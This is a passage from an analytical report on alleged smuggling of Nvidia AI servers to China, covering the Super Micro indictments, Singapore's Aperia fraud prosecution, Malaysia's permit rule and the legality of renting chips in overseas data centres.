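According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Alibaba was one of several end customers in China. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any of the brokers, and that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

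### Three reviews and a hold

Super Micro's compliance team had doubts about Company-1 long before the arrests. In the quarter ending in June 2024, Company-1 brought Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue, and at one point it was Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer. The rapid growth led the team to audit Company-1 that October and pause shipments. The team paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. The $510 million of servers shipped between late April and mid-May.

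Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, agreed with Company-1's executives on how to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. Comparing space with purchases is a sensible test, but it depends on the lease being real. An auditor who had looked up the landlord independently and called to confirm the tenancy would have had a good chance of exposing a forgery.

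A third review followed in August 2025, and Company-1 allegedly paid to entertain one of the auditors off-site. Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. That hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the first indictment in March 2026.

Why BIS first looked into Company-1 is unclear. The agency may have reacted to something in the August audit, since its request came so soon afterwards. Or it may have been watching for some time, because Company-1's growth would have shown in import records and in Super Micro's accounts. The hold stopped further sales, but it came about three months after the $510 million of servers allegedly left for China.

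### Replica servers

Prosecutors allege that the servers Company-1 was supposed to be storing were already in China by the time of the August audit, and that the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies of Super Micro's machines, in their place. Prosecutors published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented.

Some of the same replicas allegedly appeared again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to check the shipments itself. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas before that visit, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. BIS had asked for the hold four months earlier, so the Commerce inspectors may well have arrived suspicious. The prosecutors' March announcement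 does not give the result of either inspection.

An inspector who only counted boxes would have found the right number. Opening some of them would have helped little, because the replicas were built to look like the real machines. Even comparing serial numbers with the invoices could have failed, because a serial number sticker can be moved from one server to another.

What a replica cannot do is run. An inspector who connects one to power and asks the chips inside for their own electronic identifiers will get no reply. If every machine in the warehouse is fake, testing one is enough. If only some are, the inspector has to test several, picked at random. The chance of missing the fraud is roughly:

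(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Here *f* is the share of machines that are fake and *n* is the number tested. If half the machines were fake, an inspector who tested five would miss the fraud only about 3% of the time. If a tenth were fake, that chance would rise to 59%, and the inspector would need to test 22 machines to bring it below 10%.

Such a test is much easier in a data center than in a warehouse, which may not have enough electricity or cooling for a large AI server. This makes storage a convenient place to hide a shortfall. Nvidia's discovery of Megaspeed's missing hardware in extra warehouses would therefore be far more convincing if someone had switched the machines on. Nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed of using replicas.

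### Shao and the order through Japan

The December indictment focuses on a customer that allegedly hid behind a front company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and allegedly used his own companies to conceal that the servers he ordered were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say he also financed the purchases, whereas the March charges did not name a source of the money.

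Super Micro had by then refused to deal with Megaspeed, placing a compliance hold on the company in late February 2025, about four months before Nvidia's own ban. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what allegedly happened next. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

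Inquisitr produces its articles with AI tools, so the details should be treated with some caution. But *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) also describes an order for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company, and adds that some had Blackwell chips and that Megaspeed was to receive them. Neither article reports whether Super Micro filled the order. At the prices used above, 1,000 servers would cost roughly $230 million to $360 million and hold about 8,000 chips.

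If this account is right, Super Micro's check on Megaspeed worked but was then evaded by putting another company's name on the purchase order. A buyer in Japan, a close US ally, would probably also attract less suspicion than one in Singapore or Thailand. Super Micro's compliance staff could have caught the substitution only by asking who the Japanese company's customer was and checking the answer with someone other than Liaw or Sun.

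Liaw's messages to Shao are the main published evidence that he knew whom he was selling to. Around April 1, 2025, about five weeks after the hold, he allegedly thanked Shao "for bringing big business!" Later that month he asked for a picture of Megaspeed's boss. In July, after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, he told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "can you quickly order 256 servers?" The July message does not by itself show that those servers were for Megaspeed, but the text naming Megaspeed as the real buyer would be much harder for Liaw to explain.

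The messages also bear on who was running Megaspeed. Prosecutors say a person they call "Owner-1" kept a leadership role after stepping down as managing director in November 2023. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this is Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times. Singapore's company register, though, names only Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, and Inquisitr, citing the Associated Press, reports that the indictment does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

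None of this explains the 50,000 Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's count. If servers went from Super Micro through a Japanese buyer and straight to China, they would not appear in the Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, and would be in addition to those 50,000 chips.

### The alleged military links

Prosecutors make two separate claims about links to the Chinese military, which news reports tend to conflate. They allege that Shao owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, also said that Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military", and Inquisitr describes one of these customers as a conglomerate.

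Neither claim means that the servers ended up in a weapons program. A conglomerate can sell to the army through one division and run an ordinary cloud business through another, and Shao may have kept his missile components company separate from his server dealings. The claims are more useful for showing how little the seller knew. If prosecutors are right, a maker of missile parts was arranging the purchase of American AI servers, and its owner's name was not on the orders.

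### Whether Company-1 is Megaspeed

The dates make it very unlikely that Company-1 was Megaspeed under another name, even though the two indictments describe one conspiracy with overlapping defendants.

| When | Company-1 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits it and pauses shipments | |
| February 2025 | | Super Micro blocks it |
| April 2025 | Super Micro pauses shipments, then resumes | Liaw allegedly discusses its boss with Shao |
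| Late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million of its servers allegedly go to China | |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia bans sales to it |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits it again, and BIS asks for a hold | |
| December 2025 | Commerce Department inspects its purchases | |

The evidence suggests that Company-1 is not Megaspeed. Super Micro kept selling to Company-1 for months after it had blocked Megaspeed. Sun also allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer, which would make no sense if Megaspeed were Company-1, one of Super Micro's most profitable customers. Company-1 allegedly lent its name to other people's orders, while Megaspeed allegedly needed someone else's name. Bloomberg's sources also place Company-1 in Bangkok, and Megaspeed is in Singapore.

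This is an inference from the charges and the reporting on them, but a fairly safe one. It is still unclear whether some of Company-1's servers went to Megaspeed's customers. Prosecutors say the defendants acted for Megaspeed "among others", and Alibaba, which Bloomberg's sources name as a recipient of OBON's servers, was also renting computing capacity from Megaspeed. Anyone adding up smuggled chips would have to avoid counting the same servers under both names.

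### Pleas and replies

All the defendants in both indictments have faced the same three charges: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each.

Liaw, 71, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial before Judge Edgardo Ramos. His lawyers declined to comment to Reuters on the new indictment. Shao is thought to be in China, and the Associated Press could not determine whether he has a lawyer. Bloomberg wrote in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty. But the U.S. Department of Justice still listed him as a fugitive in December, and fugitives do not normally enter pleas.

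Sun pleaded not guilty in April, signed a plea agreement in September and pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls. He has therefore admitted in court that there was a plan to break the export rules, but his plea does not prove Liaw's part in it. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that any terms on cooperation are undisclosed and that the court expects to sentence Sun on September 8, 2027. Courts often postpone sentencing until a cooperating witness has testified, so the long wait may mean that Sun will testify against Liaw. The December indictment relies on exchanges between the two men, which Sun could confirm, although investigators might also have taken them from a phone.

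Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in March the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor. Liaw later left the company. Its independent directors opened their own investigation, which also covers the export compliance program. In December, the company blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process and pointed out that it had blocked Megaspeed in February 2025.

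Much of what prosecutors allege supports this defense. The replicas in August 2025 were meant to deceive Super Micro's own auditors, which would have been pointless if the whole company had been in on the scheme. But "rogue" is an odd word for one of the three, a co-founder who sat on the board, and Super Micro took in about $2.5 billion from a customer its compliance team had stopped twice. The holds were lifted while Liaw and Chang were allegedly working to remove them, and the directors' investigation will have to establish who approved that and why.

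Megaspeed is not a defendant and has denied any wrongdoing. Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part, and Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. A week before the indictment, Huang told Congress that Nvidia had no evidence of Megaspeed diverting its chips. He also said diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". In the Company-1 orders, the alleged wrongdoing took place much closer to Nvidia, inside the server maker that bought its chips. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report to investors while it examines possible export control violations.

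## Singapore's fraud case over servers sold to local companies

In February 2025, a year before the first Super Micro indictment, police in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server makers about who would use the machines they were buying. Prosecutors later put the amount at about $390 million. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia. Prosecutors based the charges on the alleged lies because Singapore does not enforce US export rules.

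Two of the men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were senior executives at Aperia, a Singapore cloud business and Nvidia partner. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. At a bail hearing in March 2025, prosecutors attributed about $250 million to Wei and Woon and $140 million to Li, as Devaraj (2025) reported in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*.

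The case began with an anonymous tip-off. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said the tip had not come from the United States or any other government. Investigators then looked at 22 people and companies, according to Mothership (2025).

### From three defendants to five, and six companies

In August 2025, a prosecutor asked for another eight weeks because of the "significant scale" of the investigation (Alkhatib, 2025, *Nvidia chips probe*). In April 2026, police charged a fourth person, Aperia's finance chief Jenny Lim.

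The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of the charges. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of three Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers. In November 2023, Li allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold its servers and lease them to other companies. Prosecutors also charged all four companies. The Aperia executives face money laundering charges, including one over a S$55 million house (about US$43 million) that Wei allegedly bought partly with the proceeds.

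On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over transactions involving some of the servers. Two companies where Shi held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi faces one charge per transaction for consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

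The 917 servers are probably a large part of the case. At $227,000 each, the price in the attempted Thai purchase of 2023, they would cost about $208 million, compared with the $250 million that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon. If each server held eight chips, they would contain more than 7,300 in total. Both estimates are rough because prosecutors have not published the server models. The $250 million figure also dates from before prosecutors added Asus and extended the period.

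Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 and that his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". The Aperia companies also deny wrongdoing. Woon, Lim and Li had not indicated their pleas by then. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or any of the three server makers of wrongdoing.

Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Wei's lawyers have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. US rules changed repeatedly in those 15 months, which could explain why a company misjudged whether a sale needed a license. But the changes are a weaker defense against the charge that Aperia's executives misstated who would use the servers.

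### What prosecutors must prove

The offense is fraud by false representation under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. It carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the main US charge against Liaw.

The alleged lie in the Dell charge is that Aperia International was buying the servers for its own use, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Prosecutors must therefore prove that the accused made this statement to the supplier, that it was false, and that the accused made it dishonestly. For the three executives, prosecutors must also prove a conspiracy.

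Dishonesty may be the hardest of these to prove, because an end-user statement is a promise about the future. A buyer might really intend to keep a server, then lose the customer it was meant for and sell the machine six months later, without having lied in the original statement. Prosecutors need evidence of what the buyer intended when ordering, such as a resale contract that predates the purchase order. The 41 transactions with Shi's companies could provide this evidence if the dates fit. It would also be hard to explain that many resales as changes of plan.

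A US prosecutor has to connect the servers to a destination that needed a license, such as China. Proving a conspiracy to export them there is enough, so the prosecutor doesn't have to track every server. The Singapore charge doesn't require a link to such a destination. If Aperia had sold its servers to a Malaysian company that ran them in Johor, no US license would have been needed at the time, but the statement to Dell would still have been false. Conversely, a company that truthfully named itself as the end user and later moved its servers to Shanghai would have broken US law, but a Singapore court might find that it hadn't lied about the end user.

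This makes the evidence much easier to collect, because prosecutors don't have to find a server in a Chinese data center. Much of what they need, such as emails to suppliers, resale invoices and bank records, should be in Singapore.

Fraud law also has gaps, because it applies only if somebody asks the buyer a question and gets a false answer. A cloud company that keeps its servers and rents them to a customer in Beijing is still the servers' end user in the sense used here, so it can truthfully say so. Li's alleged statement to Super Micro openly mentioned leasing. The problem, according to the prosecution, was that Luxuriate Your Life was never going to hold the machines.

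### The alleged victim's records

A fraud case normally relies on the victim to provide the false statements it was given and explain what it would have done if it had known the truth. Singapore has had trouble getting this evidence from Super Micro. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the company's cooperation as "limited". Singaporean officials asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but say they received little.

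The ministry was describing the Megaspeed investigation, which began in the same month as the Aperia case and involved the same suspected offense. Police were trying to establish whether servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore, and could not do so from Singaporean paperwork alone. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. Six other people are still under investigation, and none of them has been in Singapore since it began.

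The final location matters less only if the lie was about the end user. If the lie was about the destination, Singapore needs foreign records almost as much as a US prosecutor does. When Shanmugam first explained the Aperia case, in March 2025, he said in part that customs documents might have misstated where the servers would end up, in which case the fraud was against Singapore's own agencies. But the charges police have since described all concern statements to suppliers.

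The *Liaw* indictment could complicate any fraud case involving Super Micro, because US prosecutors allege that two people at the company helped a buyer prepare false end-user records. If employees who handled an order knew the truth, a defense lawyer could argue that the buyer deceived nobody. Nothing published so far connects Liaw or Chang to Aperia's orders.

The US and Singapore have been slow to share information with each other. Singapore first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed in June 2025, on the day BIS agents arrived to inspect the company, four months into Singapore's own investigation. In April 2026, Shanmugam told parliament that the US had not approached his government with information about any Singaporean involvement in the March indictment (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

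### The route through Malaysia

Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. In March 2025 Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming the servers had then gone elsewhere, but that he did not want to speculate. Officials have still not publicly traced them beyond Malaysia.

A seller would not necessarily have found the first leg odd, because a Singapore cloud company with a data center in Johor would have sent its servers the same way. Many companies order and pay from Singapore for equipment they use elsewhere. AsiaOne reports that a minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, although Nvidia billed far more than that to Singaporean entities.

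EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, places servers bought by Aperia Cloud Services in China. It reports that the Dell servers, which had H800 chips, later appeared in Chinese government filings linked to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. Alice Huang founded Longteng, according to Agence France-Presse. Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng got the servers or whether Huang was involved.

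The chip model makes this finding harder to interpret. Nvidia's H800, made for China, needed no license until late 2023. If Aperia bought the servers before then and passed them on promptly, the shipment may have been legal under US law. If it bought them later, the shipment needed a license. EconoTimes gives no purchase date. It is also odd that a Singaporean cloud company would want H800s for its own use, since it could buy full H100s.

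### What Malaysia and Singapore did next

On the day of Shanmugam's press conference, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the allegation. In April 2025, police began investigating whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub or working through local proxy companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

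In July 2025 the trade ministry went further and announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a Malaysian permit, effective immediately. It relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping unlisted goods they know or reasonably suspect will be misused.

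In principle, this rule fills the gap in the Singapore approach. It brought moving a server from Johor to Shanghai without a permit under Malaysian law, and Malaysian customs officers have the best chance of seeing the server leave. But the rule came too late for the Aperia orders, the last of which date from February 2025. It also relies on exporters to apply for permits. A smuggler who repacks servers in unmarked boxes, as the logistics firm in the Company-1 case allegedly did, will not apply, so customs would have to find the boxes without an application to go on.

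There is little public evidence of enforcement. In November 2026, 16 months after the announcement, the trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit had re-exported any chips, and whether those transactions were lawful, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry also tightened its checks on re-exports, The Star reported in *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026). Six days later, a deputy minister promised a review of AI chip shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). If the permit system had been recording every departure since July 2025, much of this work should have been unnecessary.

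Lenders reacted faster. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. The stalled deals hurt honest operators too, and they give the government a stronger reason to enforce its permit rule than the rule itself did. The new US license requirements for both countries do the same.

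Singapore has mostly relied on its existing law. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the problem was enforcement rather than a lack of laws, though he did not rule out changing them. A month later, Singapore Customs issued a circular on exports of advanced chips and AI technology. According to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, the circular repeats the government's position that companies should trade transparently and take other countries' export rules into account. It is guidance for exporters and does not create a permit requirement like Malaysia's or require data centers to report which chips they hold. So far, Singapore has backed its position mainly through the fraud prosecution.

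### A real-estate company in Florida

A buyer can obtain restricted chips without running a cloud business. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against four people over exports allegedly made through Janford Realtor, the Tampa real-estate company. Prosecutors said the company had never taken part in a property deal. They alleged that 400 A100 chips reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted two more attempts involving H100s and H200s.

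The buyer in this case was in the United States, so the first sale was domestic and needed no export license. The alleged crime was exporting the chips, which were bound for China. Under Singapore's approach, the case would have depended on what the company told its supplier.

The two cases also differ in size. Four hundred A100s fill 50 servers of eight chips each, about a twentieth of the 917 servers that Aperia International allegedly passed to Shi's companies. A buyer placing such a small order through a reseller apparently did not need a convincing story.

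## Renting chips abroad instead of moving them to China

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without anyone smuggling them. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, buys the servers, truthfully declares itself the end user and installs them in a local data center. The Chinese company leases the servers, sends its data and training program, and retrieves the results. Until November 2026, US law generally allowed this. Megaspeed's records include a $2.12 billion deposit from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which shows how large such deals could get.

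### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

Huang and Lin (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal article, that four engineers from an unnamed Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

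They flew because sending 80 terabytes over the internet could have taken months. It would take about 74 days at a steady 100 megabits per second, or a little over a week at ten times that speed. The company evidently didn't expect a fast link out of China. The results were much easier to bring back. If they came to 500 gigabytes, even the slow connection could have carried them in about 11 hours, and they would have fit on one of the 60 drives.

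The engineers also spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country.

The company had first used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, and the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The Malaysian entity had three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Since the law generally allowed data centers to rent to Chinese customers, the change probably had more to do with the sellers' own checks than with any legal requirement.

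Malaysia's government said the following week that it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Huang and Lin also describe a Beijing technology firm that took over a lease for 200 AI servers in Malaysia. The data center had set them aside for an American cloud company, so Chinese and American renters were competing for the same machines. In another case, a fund manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease to them. One investor, who put in $5 million, recalled that the pitch promised returns to anyone who moved quickly "before the rules tighten up".

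### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal also says it traced 2,300 newer Nvidia chips to Indonesia. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, the California server maker that also appears in Megaspeed's records. Aivres then sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's report on the investigation. The chips' user was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health.

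The 32 racks hold 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 in total, equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, close to the $45,000 that Malaysian customs data imply for Megaspeed's GB300s. This seems to be an ordinary price with no obvious smuggler's markup, though a renter also has to cover the cloud company's profit.

Indosat bought the racks after it had secured INF Tech as a client. A telecom company has good commercial reasons to find a customer before spending $100 million. But because Aivres, the seller, helped arrange the deal with INF Tech, it knew before shipping the chips that a Chinese company would use them.

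Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, though some people worried that blacklisted companies might use the same route. One blacklisted company, Inspur, was already connected to the selling side of the deal through its one-third stake in Aivres's parent.

US officials were slow to learn how common such leases were. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad in August 2026. The review came after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, drew attention to the practice.

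### Why renting was not an export

The legal basis for these leases is older than the chip controls. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS reasoned that a company supplying computing capacity ships no "commodity, software, or technology" to the customer, so export rules don't cover the service (BIS, 2009). The company is also not the exporter if a foreign customer sends its results abroad, and it doesn't have to ask the customer's nationality.

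BIS reaffirmed this position in a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014). The firm warned that some common practices could still bring a cloud service under export law. For example, sending controlled software to a customer is an export even if providing the computing is not. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the 2014 opinion dealt with customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it. It adds that BIS wrote these opinions about specific facts and did not intend them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

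The cloud service that BIS considered in 2009 was quite different from a lease in Jakarta. According to the letter to BIS, many customers shared a pool of computers, and the provider could not see what they were running. At the time, US rules barred nationals of Iran and four other countries from using certain exported computers, even over a network. BIS decided that this ban did not apply to a cloud where it was impossible to tell which customer was on which machine. A company that leases 32 racks to one startup knows who is on which machine, so it could not rely on that part of the reasoning. The main argument, that nothing has been shipped to the customer, applies in both cases.

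The law firm Wiley likewise writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

In the 2009 opinion, BIS did warn that Americans need a license to provide any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowing includes being aware of a "high probability" that the service will be used this way, so a provider could not avoid the rule simply by not asking. But the restriction covers US persons, so a Malaysian cloud company with no Americans involved would usually be outside it. Treasury sanctions could separately forbid serving particular people or countries.

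The sale of the chips to the cloud company was still an export. If the supplier knew the chips were meant for the Chinese military, separate rules on military end users applied. A Chinese company could rent servers from a Malaysian-owned cloud in Kuala Lumpur, but under the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers, its own subsidiary there could not buy the same servers without a license.

In May 2025, the Trump administration warned that US companies should take steps to prevent customers from using American chips to train Chinese AI models. This was guidance rather than a ban. Huang and Lin note that there are usually several intermediaries between the chip designer and the Chinese user, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking the rules or ignoring the guidance.

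### What BIS now claims about past leases

In its November 2026 rule, BIS also made several claims about the legal status of earlier leases. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

The dispute probably depends on who a chip is for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and notes that exporting advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a license. On a narrow reading, the GB200 racks in Jakarta were for Indosat, which bought them, owns them and keeps them in its own country. On a broad reading, they were for INF Tech, because it had already signed up as the tenant when Indosat ordered them. If the broad reading is right, a seller that knew about the tenant needed a license years before the new rule.

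There is a lot of evidence against the broad reading. Two trade groups, the National Foreign Trade Council and BSA, told BIS that new cloud controls would contradict its past advice, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). Members of Congress also believed that BIS lacked the power to regulate the use of chips over a network. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access. His statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leases were already illegal, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

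BIS can reply that a license requirement on the sale of a chip does not depend on whether renting it out later counts as an export. The 2009 opinion covers the cloud company's service to its customer, not the server maker's sale to the cloud company. A seller who knew that a Chinese company would be the only user is therefore in a weaker legal position than a cloud company that later rented out spare servers.

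BIS had already made companies nervous in May 2026 by confirming that sales to Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed a license. It told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But BIS also referred exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which the firm took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. A company that reported a lease it had always considered legal would be conceding that the broad reading of the rules was correct.

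### Renting and smuggling from the customer's side

For a Chinese AI company, renting has advantages over buying smuggled servers. Rented servers come with a warranty and normal support, which Nvidia says it won't provide for diverted systems. Nobody has to pay brokers and front companies or risk losing a shipment at a border. The renter also doesn't need a building with enough electricity, although it may still have to finance the hardware, as Apex apparently did at Megaspeed.

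The main drawback of renting abroad is that a foreign company controls the servers holding the renter's data and finished model, and a foreign government's laws apply to them. Smuggled servers in Shanghai would suit a company with secret work much better. Distance also slows research, since an engineer who flies to Kuala Lumpur and then finds a mistake in the data may have to start again.

The risk of losing access became much clearer in November 2026. Early that month, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On November 12, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve computing capacity abroad before the US tightened its rules, and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese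 AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people.

The new rule followed within days and gave data centers already serving large Chinese customers 90 days to get a license, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The deadline for those without one is February 17, 2027. A company renting through Megaspeed had a more immediate problem, because two of its landlords had dropped it by early December. None of this affects a company that already has smuggled servers running in China.

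For a Chinese company, the legal risks of renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones differ less than one might expect. Most of the legal risk in smuggling falls on sellers and brokers outside China, who can go to prison, while buying the chips is apparently legal inside the country. Renting has also been legal, but it carries some risk. BIS put Apex on the Entity List along with Megaspeed, though Apex denies ever diverting chips.

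### Nothing is missing from the data center

Inspectors cannot detect a lease by counting chips. An inspector in Jakarta would find all 32 racks at the address on the order, with real serial numbers and working chips. The chips would pass the tests that could have exposed Company-1's replicas, and if they reported their own location, it would match the order.

The useful evidence is in the contracts and payments. An inspector would have to find out who signed the lease, who owns that company and who paid the deposit. In the hard-drive case, the signer would have been a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors, and its offshore parent would have been the only obvious reason to look further. Monitoring the network for large uploads from China would not have helped much, because the data arrived by plane.

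Renting also makes evidence from inside China harder to interpret. If a lab in Beijing releases a model clearly trained on Blackwell chips, the lab may have bought smuggled servers or rented legal ones in Malaysia. Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its smuggling estimate, so the estimate is lower than the total computing power Chinese companies can use.

A real tenant can help investigators, though. Alibaba would notice if the systems it had paid Megaspeed for did not run, and its usage records could show how many of Megaspeed's chips were switched on in a given month. That would be better evidence than seeing boxes in a warehouse. But the records would not cover chips that Alibaba never rented, and Alibaba has an interest in the outcome of any investigation.

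### The argument over allowing it

Supporters of renting argue that it keeps the United States in a stronger position than smuggling does. If relations with China worsen, a cloud company can close an account within hours and rent the chips to another customer. Nvidia told Huang and Lin that having the world's cloud services run on American rather than foreign technology "promotes national and economic security" and helps the US set global standards. Nvidia profits from every such sale, but a Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips does have less need for a Chinese alternative.

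Some companies accepted the danger was real but opposed a broad ban. In comments reported in February 2024, one urged BIS to restrict specific entities rather than whole countries, and to require cloud companies to check their customers.

The US government has only indirect leverage over the racks in Jakarta. They belong to an Indonesian company on Indonesian soil, and no US official can switch them off. The US government can threaten to withhold future chips or blacklist the company. These threats should work well on a telecom company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but they would work less well on a small cloud provider that exists to serve one Chinese customer and has no plans to expand.

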